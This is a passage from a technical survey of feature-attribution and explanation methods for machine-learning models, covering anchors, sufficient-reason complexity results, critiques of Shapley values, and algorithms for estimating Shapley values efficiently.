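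Both answers are exact, and because the model is linear, the width of the neighbourhood makes no difference. The slopes measure the effect of one more unit of each feature, while the contributions measure each feature's effect compared with a value of zero. The two can have opposite signs. If income is rescaled so that its average is zero, a below-average income has a negative contribution even when its slope is positive.

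The methods in Krishna and colleagues' results follow this division, with vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad on one side and gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on the other. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing explanations within each kind. Some of the measured disagreement is therefore a difference in units, which ranking the features doesn't remove. One participant in the user study recognised this and said the choice depended on whether the user wanted a comparison with a baseline person or the model's local behaviour.

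### The no free lunch theorem

An explanation fitted to one neighbourhood may fail in another. Han and colleagues express this as a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d(f, G) be the lowest worst-case loss that any function in G can achieve over all inputs:

d(f, G) = min_{g ∈ G} max_z ℓ(f, g, z).

By the theorem, any explanation g*, however well it fits its own neighbourhood, has a largest loss of at least d(f, G) in some other neighbourhood of x.

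To prove this, we take z to be the input where g* has its largest loss, and use the line segment from x to z as the new neighbourhood. The largest loss of g* on this segment is then its largest loss anywhere, which is at least d(f, G) because no function in G does better. With on/off features, the points between x and z aren't valid inputs, but the neighbourhood can consist of x and z alone.

In the running example, the weighted sum with the smallest worst-case error is 4x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is off by half a point for every kind of applicant. With squared error, d(f, G) is therefore 0.25. LIME with a very narrow kernel gives 5x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, which is exact for three of the four kinds of applicant. For someone with neither a wage nor savings, it gives −2 instead of 0, so any neighbourhood that includes this person includes a squared error of 4.

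The proof assumes almost nothing about f, G or the loss, so the theorem rules out little. The input z can be too far from x for the line between them to count as a neighbourhood. The theorem also concerns only the worst input, so the average error along the line could still be tiny. The theorem still allows one explanation to beat another in every neighbourhood, and one method to fit every neighbourhood well if it fits a new function each time. If f belongs to G, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem rules out nothing.

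*Position* (2026) concludes that choosing a method inevitably introduces bias, but the theorem supports only the narrower point that a simple function can't match a more complicated one everywhere. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) had already pointed out that, for local linear approximations, this means someone has to decide which of the model's outputs are important to approximate.

Han and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an experiment on 100 inputs to a neural network that predicts life expectancy. They changed the features that each explanation ranked lowest, which should barely affect the output if the ranking is good. When they set these features to zero, the output changed least for LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. When they added normally distributed noise instead, the output changed least for vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad.

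They report consistent results for their other models, which include a linear regression. The theorem is vacuous for a linear regression, so it can't explain the split. Units are a simpler explanation, since setting a feature to zero changes a linear output by the slope times the feature's value, while adding noise changes it by the slope times the noise. The experiment is still a useful warning that the choice of perturbation largely determines which method scores best in an evaluation.

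### Model recovery as a test

Han and colleagues propose a test called model recovery for choosing among methods. If the model is simple enough to belong to G, the explanation should equal the model for some setting of the method's noise.

For continuous inputs such as income, the methods that add noise (vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME) pass because they return a linear model's weights. The other five fail because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss, which evaluates g at the noise ξ instead of at the perturbed input x_ξ. Correcting the loss turns gradient × input into vanilla gradients, and Integrated Gradients into the average slope along the line.

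The same correction doesn't fully fix the methods that switch features on and off. Suppose the model is sin(πx₁) and x₁ = 1. The output is 0 whether the feature is on or off, so the model seems to ignore a feature it uses.

For binary inputs, continuous noise would produce invalid values, so Han and colleagues recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. But multiplying by a mask can't change a 0 to a 1, so an explanation for an applicant without savings can't recover the model's weight on savings. For other discrete inputs, such as the number of missed payments, none of the eight methods has suitable noise, and the user would have to design one that does.

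Han and colleagues ran their experiments on two datasets, the World Health Organization's life expectancy records (2,938 rows and 20 features) and 9,871 applications for home-equity credit with 24 features. They first compared standard software implementations of seven methods with their own versions, fitted through the general definition, and found that each pair gave very close explanations. They then explained a linear regression on the life expectancy data. As the theory predicts, vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad recovered the weights, and the other five methods recovered the weights times the inputs. A logistic regression on the credit data gave similar results.

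One objection is that the test covers only models that hardly need explaining. Han and colleagues accept that recovery is impossible in general, because the model is usually more complicated than anything in G. Vanilla gradients pass the test but miss the lender's income threshold. Failing the test isn't always a fault either. At 0.1 points per £1,000, an income of £30,000 contributes 3 points compared with no income, and a user who wants the weight can divide by 30. The test is more useful for identifying a method's units than for ranking methods by quality. It also doesn't set the neighbourhood's width, which Han and colleagues leave to the user.

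Several methods for neural networks fall outside the scheme. Han and colleagues exclude guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and Grad-CAM, citing earlier work that found that their attributions don't depend on the model. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation use special rules to pass credit backwards through the network, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different explanations. Methods that report only the absolute value of each slope can't recover a negative weight.

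### Reporting the choices

If the answer depends on so many choices, a reader needs to know what they were. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for any study that uses feature attributions. Here it is filled in for the baseline Shapley values (4, 1, 0):

| What to report | In the running example |
|---|---|
| Model and the output explained | The formula f; the score, not the decision to approve |
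| Features, grouping and display | Three separate features; signed values, not rescaled |
| Reference input | All zeros |
| Value function or perturbation distribution | Absent features take their reference values |
| Path or sampling of feature sets | All eight sets |
| Axioms satisfied | Completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity |
| Samples, random seeds and uncertainty | None, because the calculation is exact |
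| Sanity check: do the values change with the model? | Yes; changing the 2 in f to 0 gives (3, 0, 0) |
| Fidelity or stability | 4x₁ + x₂ misses two of the four kinds of applicant by 1 point |
| Known failure modes | Half the queries are off-manifold; the interaction is hidden |

Two models that make the same prediction can have different explanations for it. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares such pairs of models on 20 datasets. In 76.8 per cent of the pairs, the explanations differed in at least one of the top three features, and in 8 per cent they had none of the three in common.

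Sarpong and Commey also suggest a procedure for when two methods disagree. The user first checks that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compares their value functions and reference inputs, and then measures each method's approximation error against a run with more samples. The user should report a real disagreement only if all of these match. Following this procedure would have revealed the difference between the marginal and conditional values in the running example, but a user can complete every check and still have chosen a neighbourhood that doesn't suit the question.

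They also argue that a disagreement between methods based on different choices reflects those choices, not the model. This claim is too strong, because occlusion measures the full effect and so differs from the baseline Shapley value only when f contains an interaction. A disagreement between two methods that use the same units and reference can therefore be evidence that the model isn't additive.

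*GRANITE* (2026) uses this to trace disagreements to interactions and to dependence between features, and searches for regions of the input space where the explanations agree. In the running example, one such region would be the applicants without savings, for whom the score is 3x₁ and both methods attribute 3 points to a wage. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead makes agreement between explanation methods part of the model's training objective. That may give future users more consistent explanations, but it can't resolve a disagreement about a decision an existing model has already made.

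## Rules and small feature sets that settle a prediction

The explanations compared so far give every feature a number. An explanation can instead list a few conditions that are enough to produce the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Such a rule doesn't show how much each feature adds, but a reader can see at once which other cases it covers.

Suppose the lender in the running example approves anyone who scores at least 3. Every applicant with a wage scores 3 or 5, and every applicant without one scores 0, so x₁ = 1 guarantees a yes for every input. In the data, x₃ = 1 also guarantees a yes, because everyone with a payroll account has a wage. But the off-manifold input (0, 1, 1) gets a no, so whether the payroll account settles the prediction depends on which inputs we count.

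### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for rules that almost always hold. Let A be a set of conditions that x meets, and let z be a random input from some distribution around x. The precision of A is the probability that the model gives z the same prediction as x when z meets the conditions, and its coverage is the probability that z meets them:

prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z meets A), cov(A) = P(z meets A).

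An anchor is a rule with a precision of at least τ, set here to 0.95. The goal is to find the anchor with the most coverage, because a rule that repeats every detail of x always has a precision of 1 but covers almost no other inputs.

For tables, z keeps the values of the features named in the rule, and its other values are copied from a validation record. This is marginal removal, so the rule x₃ = 1 has a precision of ½ in the running example. If z had to be a real applicant, the rule's precision would be 1.

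The search starts from an empty rule and tries adding each possible condition. To limit queries, it samples mainly from the rule that currently looks best and the next-best one, until it can distinguish them with enough confidence. It keeps the ten best rules at each length and extends those. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the default software looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the most coverage, because calculating coverage can take a lot of computation.

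Ribeiro and colleagues first tested anchors with simulated users on three datasets and three kinds of model. Predictions based on an anchor were right 93 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 66 to 81 per cent for predictions from LIME's coefficients. However, the simulated user applied LIME's coefficients to every new case, however different. When the researchers restricted LIME to cases where it matched the anchors' precision, LIME covered more cases in five of the nine comparisons and anchors covered more in four.

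They also asked 26 students to predict a model's outputs, with the option of answering "I don't know". After one explanation of an income model, students with an anchor answered 43 per cent of the questions and got them all right. Students with a LIME explanation answered 89 per cent and got 68 per cent of those right. LIME therefore led to correct answers on more of the questions, about 61 per cent, but also to wrong answers on about 28 per cent. Anchors suit users for whom a wrong guess is worse than no guess. Anchors were not always more precise, though. After a second explanation on the same dataset, students with LIME got 90 per cent of their answers right, against 87 per cent for students with anchors.

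Anchors are least useful near a decision boundary. The model gave one man a 57 per cent chance of a high income, and his anchor needed nine of his twelve features.

### Exact guarantees

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines a set of features S as a sufficient reason for a prediction f(x) if f(y) = f(x) for every input y that agrees with x on S. Other researchers call such a set an abductive explanation or a certificate. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient.

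Queries alone can rarely provide such a guarantee. If a rule leaves 30 on/off features free, more than a billion inputs meet it, and the model's prediction could differ on any input that was not queried. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, consider models in which at most k features are enough to settle any prediction. Even when a model is known to have this property, finding a sufficient set can take on the order of 2ᵏ queries or more.

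Knowing more about the model class can make the problem much easier. Suppose a classifier is monotone, meaning that switching a feature on never turns a yes into a no. We then need only one query to check whether a set of features guarantees a yes. We switch all the other features off, and if the answer is yes, every other case is at least as favourable. An algorithm by Angluin switches features off one at a time and leaves each one off if the answer is still yes. In the running example, it uses three queries to keep the wage and drop the savings and the payroll account.

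Finding the smallest set can still require many queries to the classifier. *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (2022) proves that, for some monotone classifiers, the number of queries needed is at least half the number of feature sets of that size. If the smallest set has 5 of 30 features, that means at least about 71,000 queries.

In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) use the model's structure instead. They write the model as a list of constraints for a solver, a program that either finds values meeting all the constraints or proves that none exist. Their method starts with every feature fixed at its value in x and frees one feature at a time. At each step, the solver searches for an input that agrees with x on the remaining fixed features but gets a different prediction. If no such input exists,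 the feature stays free. One search per feature is enough to produce a minimal set.

The method is described as model-agnostic because it works on any model that can be written as constraints, but it needs the model's formula, so it isn't model-agnostic in the stricter sense.

A minimal set isn't always the smallest. Consider a lender that approves anyone with x₁, or with both x₂ and x₃. At (1, 1, 1), freeing x₁ first leaves {x₂, x₃}, although {x₁} would be enough. To find the smallest set, a second algorithm by Ignatiev and colleagues collects counterexamples. Each one differs from x on some features, and a sufficient set has to fix at least one of those features. At each step, the algorithm picks the smallest set that rules out every counterexample found so far, and it stops when the solver can't find another.

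### How hard the problem is

Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard these tasks are for different models with on/off features. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

| Task | Decision tree | Weighted sum with a threshold | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a set is sufficient | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
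| Count the inputs that meet a rule and get a yes | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Complexity theorists expect no fast algorithm for any entry with a technical name. For a tree, we can check whether a set is sufficient by following every branch that agrees with it and comparing the leaves. For a weighted sum, we can find the smallest set by fixing the features with the greatest effect first, until even the worst values of the others can't push the sum across the threshold. Neural networks have no such shortcut, because proving that a set is sufficient means ruling out every counterexample, and finding the smallest set also requires searching over sets. Random forests are no easier, according to a review of earlier results by Koriche and colleagues.

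These results concern the worst case, and some networks will be much easier to explain than the worst one of the same size. Ignatiev and colleagues computed explanations for neural networks trained on well-known datasets.

### Allowing a small error

Exact sets can also be too large to use. In an invented example from Koriche and colleagues, it takes six conditions to guarantee a loan approval, yet only 2 per cent of applicants who meet two of these conditions, on income and debt, would be refused.

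Allowing errors makes explanations shorter, but it can make the shortest one harder to find. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) compares three versions of the problem of finding the smallest set of features that settles a neural network's prediction. If the other features take fixed reference values, one query can check a set, and the problem is NP-complete. If they can take any values, it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. If the prediction only has to hold with high probability, it is NP^PP-hard, because checking a set involves counting the inputs that give the same prediction.

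Allowing errors also undermines the method of freeing one feature at a time. An exactly sufficient set stays sufficient when we add features, but a rule that allows errors can lose precision. Suppose a classifier with three coin-flip features outputs yes unless exactly two are on, and we want a rule for (1, 1, 1) with a precision of at least 60 per cent. Fixing all three features gives 100 per cent. Freeing any one of them lowers this to 50 per cent, so the method stops with three conditions, even though the rule with no conditions has a precision of 62.5 per cent.

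*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that even a minimal set of features is hard to find for decision trees when errors are allowed, although it is easy to find without errors. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that the smallest such set is also hard to approximate. Fast algorithms exist for some restricted kinds of tree, and *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) gives one for a relaxed version of the problem on linear models. Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider look for further tractable cases among trees, decision lists and decision sets in *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models*.

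Anchors use sampling to avoid exact counting. With 1,000 queries, we can estimate a precision of 95 per cent to within about 1.4 points. But the search for conditions is heuristic, so it may return a much longer rule than necessary. In *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024), every anchor exceeded the 95 per cent threshold, while exact sufficient explanations, computed from the trees, almost always reached 100 per cent.

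Blanc and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm that needs only queries and does limit the length of the explanation. It repeatedly finds the remaining feature whose value most often changes the output and fixes it at its value in x. The guarantee holds for most but not all inputs, and only when every combination of feature values is equally likely, which is rarely true of real data.

### Probabilistic linear explanations

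A rule can't show whether a condition raised or lowered a numerical prediction, so Koriche, Lagniez and Tran replaced the rule with a short weighted sum in *Probabilistic Explanations for Regression Models* (2025). They extended the method to classifiers in 2026. For a customer offered a loan at 8 per cent, the weighted sum might show that a low debt ratio took 3 points off the rate and a short credit history added 11.

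Features take the values −1 and 1, and the model's output lies between −1 and 1. An explanation is a list of weights w, at most k of them non-zero, that satisfies the anchoring condition

w·x = f(x),

where w·x is the weighted sum at x. This is the same requirement as Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy.

To judge an explanation, Koriche and colleagues consider the inputs z that it can't distinguish from x, meaning those with the same weighted sum. The relevance error measures how much the model's outputs at these inputs differ from its output at x:

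R(w) = E[¼(f(z) − f(x))² | w·z = w·x].

For a classifier with outputs −1 and 1, the squared term is 1 when the predictions differ and 0 when they agree. Unless some weights cancel out, w·z equals w·x only when z matches x on every feature with a non-zero weight. The relevance error is then 1 minus the precision of the rule that fixes those features, so a weighted sum can be judged by its precision, like an anchor.

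Minimising the relevance error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks. Koriche and colleagues minimise the fidelity error instead, which is easy to estimate by sampling:

F(w) = E[¼(w·z − f(z))²].

The inputs z come from the same kind of neighbourhood as in the LIME example, with q = e^−σ, so a larger σ keeps the samples closer to x. Under the anchoring condition, the two errors satisfy

R(w) ≤ (1 + e^−σ)ᵏ F(w).

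Wherever w·z = w·x, the weighted sum equals f(x), so the squared terms in R and F are identical. F also includes the errors at all other inputs, so R can't exceed F divided by the probability that w·z = w·x. That equality holds whenever the k features in the explanation all keep their values, so its probability is at least 1/(1 + e^−σ)ᵏ.

For k = 5, the factor is 32 at σ = 0, 4.8 at σ = 1, 1.9 at σ = 2 and 1.3 at σ = 3. The bound works in only one direction, since an explanation can identify features that settle the prediction and still have a high fidelity error if it fits badly elsewhere.

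A low relevance error is also weaker evidence of a good explanation when σ is large. In the running example at σ = 2, each feature changes with probability 12 per cent. An explanation that uses only the payroll account therefore has a relevance error of 12 per cent, even though the classifier ignores that feature. A constant explanation, which uses no features, would have the same error.

### Two algorithms and their results

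Both algorithms sample inputs near x, query the model and fit a weighted sum under the two conditions. The exact algorithm gives each feature a switch that allows or forbids a non-zero weight, limits the number switched on to k, and passes the problem to an optimisation solver. The faster algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, starts with the constant f(x). It then alternates between adjusting the weights to reduce the error and moving to the nearest weights that satisfy both conditions.

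The guarantees are loose. With 100 features and k = 5, the exact method needs about 2.9 million samples to ensure that its estimate of the fidelity error is within 0.1 of the true error. At σ = 1, the theory for the faster method allows an error more than 500 times the smallest possible, but its errors were within 6 per cent of the exact method's on all 16 test datasets.

Koriche and colleagues trained a neural network on each dataset and explained its output for ten inputs, making 160 tasks. They used k = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 samples. LIME missed f(x) in all 160 tasks, and in seven of the 80 classification tasks it missed by more than 1, on a scale where the two classes are −1 and 1. MAPLE missed f(x) in 84 per cent of tasks, and its average number of non-zero weights ranged from 1 on one dataset to 598 on another. These are some of the results:

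| Dataset | Fidelity error: exact | LIME | MAPLE | Relevance error: exact | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.284 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.104 | 0.094 | 0.199 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Adult (income) | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.269 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao (place records) | 0.224 | 0.190 | 0.188 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.032 | 0.038 |

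Where LIME had a lower fidelity error than the exact method, its advantage tended to be larger when its explanation's value at x was further from f(x). On relevance error, LIME was worse on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other. Since relevance error usually depends only on which features an explanation uses, LIME must have chosen features that settle the prediction less well. On the four datasets where the researchers varied the sample size, LIME did worse even with 100,000 samples than both new methods did with 100.

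MAPLE had a lower fidelity error than LIME on the six datasets with more than 100 on/off features, but there it could use any number of weights, while LIME was limited to five. Koriche and colleagues left MAPLE out of the relevance comparison for that reason. They also didn't include a constant in that comparison, so the results don't show how much of the low relevance error comes from sampling close to x.

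The exact method proved its answer optimal in every task with up to 69 on/off features. It did so in only two of the 60 tasks with 149 or more, where it usually reached its two-minute limit. The faster method took at most 0.14 seconds on a graphics processor, even with 1,652 features.

### Shapley values and irrelevant features

Sufficient sets also provide a way to test Shapley values. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature also appears in no minimal set of changes that would alter the prediction. They show that Shapley values can be nonzero for irrelevant features and zero for relevant ones.

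A Shapley value can be zero for a feature that settles the prediction and nonzero for an irrelevant one. This happens in a model with two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is 0 if x₂ = 1 and 4 if x₂ = 0. At (1, 1), fixing x₁ settles the output, so x₂ is irrelevant. Let the value function be the average output given the known features, which is 1.5 when neither feature is known. Adding x₁ first lowers the average from 1.5 to 1, and adding it after x₂ raises it from 0.5 to 1. These effects cancel, so x₁ gets a Shapley value of 0 and x₂ gets −0.5, the whole difference between the output and the average. The 0 doesn't mean that x₁ is unimportant, because changing x₁ alone lowers the output from 1 to 0.

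The problem also occurs in models with only yes-or-no outputs. This matters because the example would prove little if 0, 1 and 4 were only class labels, since averaging them would then make no sense. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs yes-or-no models with four or more features in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest Shapley value. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the results to models whose outputs can't change faster than a fixed rate.

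One objection is that "irrelevant" can also mean that the model never depends on the feature. Merrick and Taly, in *The Explanation Game* (2019), prove that such a feature gets a Shapley value of zero if absent features take their values from reference inputs. In the example, the model does depend on x₂, though only when x₁ = 0. The Shapley value of x₂ correctly describes how the average output changes when we learn x₂, not what settles the output at (1, 1).

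Another objection is that the Shapley value has other definitions. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that it criticizes the well-established one, which Lundberg and Lee used. Switching to a reference input of zeros wouldn't solve the problem either, because in the example x₁ would get −1 and the irrelevant x₂ would get −2.

A different value function solves this problem. *The Explanation Game* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, attributes the problem to the use of average outputs. It keeps Shapley's formula but makes v(S) depend on whether the features in S are sufficient for the prediction. If we set v(S) to 1 when they are and 0 when they aren't, an irrelevant feature never changes v, so the dummy axiom gives it zero. In the example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Shapley and Shubik used the same idea in 1954 to measure voting power, by counting how often a voter's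 support turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

Computing the new scores requires checking every set of features for sufficiency, and each check is coNP-complete for a neural network. The scores also always add up to 1, so they can't show how far or in which direction a feature moved a numerical prediction.

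## The cost of computing Shapley values for different kinds of model

A Shapley value averages a feature's marginal contributions over every set of other features, so calculating it directly requires v(S) for all 2ᵈ feature sets. There are eight sets in the running example, 1,048,576 for a model with 20 features, and more than a billion for one with 30. The marginal version also averages each v(S) over background records, so with 100 records, explaining a single prediction of a 20-feature model takes over 100 million queries.

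For any model, Shapley values can be estimated by sampling some of the feature subsets instead of evaluating all of them. Faster exact methods exist for some classes of model, but they need the model's formula.

### Sampling orders

The simplest estimator, permutation sampling, draws a random order of the features, adds them one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. It repeats this with new orders and averages each feature's changes. The changes along each order add up to the total being explained, so the estimates satisfy completeness even if it draws only one order.

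In the running example, the wage adds 3 or 5 points with equal probability, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 1. The average over n orders therefore has a standard error of 1/√n, or 0.1 after 100 orders. One more decimal place of accuracy takes 100 times as many orders.

If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, every marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2 ln(2d/δ)/ε² orders are then enough for every estimate to be within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For 20 features and ε = δ = 0.05, this requires about 5,350 orders and 100,000 evaluations of v, a tenth as many evaluations as the full calculation. For 100 features, sampling requires about 660,000 evaluations and the full calculation about 10³⁰.

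### KernelSHAP

In permutation sampling, each evaluation of v helps estimate the Shapley values of only the feature just added and the one added next. KernelSHAP uses each evaluation to help estimate the Shapley values of all the features together, through a regression weighted by the Shapley kernel.

1. Evaluate v with no features and with all features, which fixes the total.
2. Draw feature sets at random, with probability proportional to their Shapley kernel weight.
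3. Evaluate v for each set, filling in the absent features from background records.
4. Fit a weighted sum with the correct total by least squares, and report its coefficients.

The kernel determines how often each set appears in the sample, so every draw counts equally in the fit. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) explain in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* that the accuracy depends on how closely a weighted sum can match v. If v is exactly additive, the regression is exact once the sample contains enough different sets.

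The public KernelSHAP software refines the method by also evaluating the complement of each sampled set (the features left out) and by not drawing the same set twice. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, measured the effect with ten evaluations per feature. On a dataset about crime in US communities, the squared error averaged 11.8 per cent of the squared size of the true values for plain KernelSHAP and 2.3 per cent for the refined version. Their method, Leverage SHAP, reduced it to 1.4 per cent.

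### How many evaluations are enough

Lundberg and Lee chose their sampling probabilities heuristically. Musco and Witter replaced them with leverage scores, which measure how much each row of a regression can affect the fit. Computing these scores for 2ᵈ rows would normally take too long for sampling to be worthwhile, but they proved that the score of a set of k features is 1 divided by the number of sets of size k. Their method, Leverage SHAP, can therefore pick a size between 1 and d − 1 at random, then pick a random set of that size.

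With on the order of d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ) evaluations, Leverage SHAP's estimates φ̃ satisfy

‖φ̃ − φ‖² ≤ εγ‖φ‖²

with probability 1 − δ. Here γ is the squared error left over in the full regression, divided by the squared size of its fitted part (after subtracting an equal share of the total from every feature). In the running example, γ is 0.23. It is zero for an additive model and large when interactions dominate.

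Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) proved the first such guarantee for KernelSHAP itself in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*. Their bound is larger than the one for leverage scores by a factor of about log d in the worst case, but it is much smaller for some models. They found no single best method in their experiments, so the original heuristic was a reasonable choice.

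Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, give a bound that does not depend on γ. If the outputs lie between −C and C, their estimator needs at most

(4dDC²/ε²) ln(2/δ)

evaluations for the Euclidean error ‖φ̃ − φ‖ to be below ε with probability 1 − δ, provided ε isn't too large. For Shapley values, D is the square of Σ 1/√(k(d − k)), summed over the sizes k from 1 to d − 1, and it never exceeds π². They also prove that one way of choosing set sizes minimises this bound. It falls between the other two:

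| Sampling method | Chance of drawing size k is proportional to | Size 1 compared with size 50, for 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1/(k(d − k)) | 25 times as likely |
| Li and colleagues' optimum | 1/√(k(d − k)) | 5 times as likely |
| Leverage SHAP | A constant | Equally likely |

For 100 features, C = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.2 million evaluations. An error of 0.1 over 100 features is typically 0.01 per feature. If the attributions sum to 1, their average is also 0.01, so a user would want a smaller ε, and halving ε quadruples the number of evaluations. The bound covers the worst possible model, and the errors measured in experiments are far smaller.

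### Pairing and the best recent estimators

In Musco and Witter's sample-size experiment, evaluating complements cut the error by a factor of roughly four or more in every setting. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why. Write Sᶜ for the complement of S, and split v into an odd part and an even part:

v_odd(S) = (v(S) − v(Sᶜ))/2, v_even(S) = (v(S) + v(Sᶜ))/2.

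The Shapley values depend only on the odd part. A feature's contributions to the even part cancel, because whatever it adds to one set, it subtracts from another set with the same weight. Paired sampling separates the two parts, so the even part adds no noise to the estimate.

In the running example, with a reference input of zeros, the odd part is −2.5 + 4x₁ + x₂. It has no interaction, so a regression on paired sets gives the exact Shapley values, 4, 1 and 0, once it has enough pairs. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that pairing accounts for interactions between two features in general, without extra computation. Pairing does not help every estimator. For the kind Li and colleagues study, it reduces the error when v(S)v(Sᶜ) is positive on average.

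Larger interactions still cause errors. OddSHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, uses boosted trees to find the most important interactions in the odd part and adds them to the regression. Regression MSR, by Witter and colleagues, fits boosted trees to the sampled values of v and calculates the trees' Shapley values exactly. It then estimates the Shapley values of the remaining error by sampling and adds them to the trees' values, which the linearity axiom permits.

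Fumagalli and colleagues compared 11 estimators at roughly 100 evaluations per feature. These are some of the mean squared errors, in units of 0.00001:

| Dataset or model | Features | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP | Regression MSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (language model) | 14 | 62 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Estate | 15 | 530 | 34 | 1.3 | 0.051 |
| ViT16 (image model) | 16 | 12 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
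| Cancer | 30 | 11 | 3.2 | 30 | 0.42 |
| NHANES (health survey) | 79 | 350 | 62 | 24 | 5.8 |
| Crime | 101 | 270,000 | 75,000 | 56,000 | 13,000 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank, but Regression MSR was more accurate on the language model and the image model. Both methods need enough samples to fit their trees, and Witter and colleagues report that Regression MSR does worse than KernelSHAP when few evaluations are available.

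Benchmarks with many features also need a model whose exact Shapley values are known. Musco and Witter used tree ensembles for this reason, as did Chen and colleagues. Estimators that fit trees would have an advantage in such a test, and their accuracy might not carry over to a neural network.

### Exact values for linear models and trees

A linear model's marginal Shapley values can be computed directly from its coefficients and the feature averages, without sampling. Decision trees require more computation, but each leaf involves only the few features on its branch.

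Suppose we compare x with one reference input. For a mixture of the two to reach a given leaf, some features must take their values from x, and others must take theirs from the reference. Let there be a features of the first kind and b of the second. As we add features in a random order, a feature of the first kind opens the leaf if the other a − 1 come before it and all b come after it. A feature of the second kind closes the leaf if all a come before it and the other b − 1 come after it. With a leaf output of c, their Shapley values are therefore

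c(a − 1)! b! / (a + b)! and −c a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!.

The running example is a tree that outputs 0 for no wage, 3 for a wage without savings and 5 for both. With a reference of zeros, the leaf with output 3 is reached when the wage comes from x and the savings from the reference, so it contributes 1.5 to the wage's Shapley value and −1.5 to that of savings. The leaf with output 5 is reached when both come from x, and it contributes 2.5 to each. The totals are 4 for the wage and 1 for savings, as before.

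Adding up the leaves takes time proportional to the size of the tree, not to 2ᵈ. Shapley values are linear in the model, so we can add the trees' results for a boosted model or average them for a regression forest. For the marginal version, we also average over reference inputs. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020, uses the tree's structure to compute marginal values exactly for a given set of reference inputs.

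Another version of TreeSHAP uses no background records. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by their shares of the training data. The result can differ from the conditional average it is meant to approximate. In the running example, if only the payroll account is present, the tree splits on the absent wage and the algorithm returns 2, whereas the average for applicants with a payroll account is 4. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can correct this difference for every tree and dataset.

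### Products of features

Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, give a fast method for models that multiply one factor per feature. Let u_j be the factor for feature j when it is present, and let absent features count as 1, so v(S) is the product of u_j over the features in S. Then

φ_i = (u_i − 1) ∫₀¹ ∏_{j≠i} (1 − t + tu_j) dt.

At each t, the integral includes every other feature with probability t. Because v is a product, its average is the product of the average factors, so there is no need to list the sets. For two features with factors 2 and 3, the formula gives Shapley values of 2 and 3, which add up to the total change of 6 − 1 = 5.

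The function inside the integral is a polynomial of degree at most d − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which replaces an integral with a weighted sum of the function's values at chosen points, integrates it exactly with d/2 points, rounded up. On a survival analysis problem with 396,065 features, Mohammadi and colleagues computed exact Shapley values for every feature in about five minutes per explanation on a graphics processor. Allowing an error of one millionth reduced the time to 0.36 seconds.

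The method also handles sums of products, including decision trees, since each leaf is a product of conditions. But it requires knowing the factors, so it does not help someone who can only query the model.

### The link to average outputs

Complexity theory explains why such shortcuts exist for some models and not others. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as deciding whether the variables in a given logical formula can be set to true or false in a way that satisfies it, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the ways to do so. Researchers don't expect to find a fast algorithm for either kind of problem.

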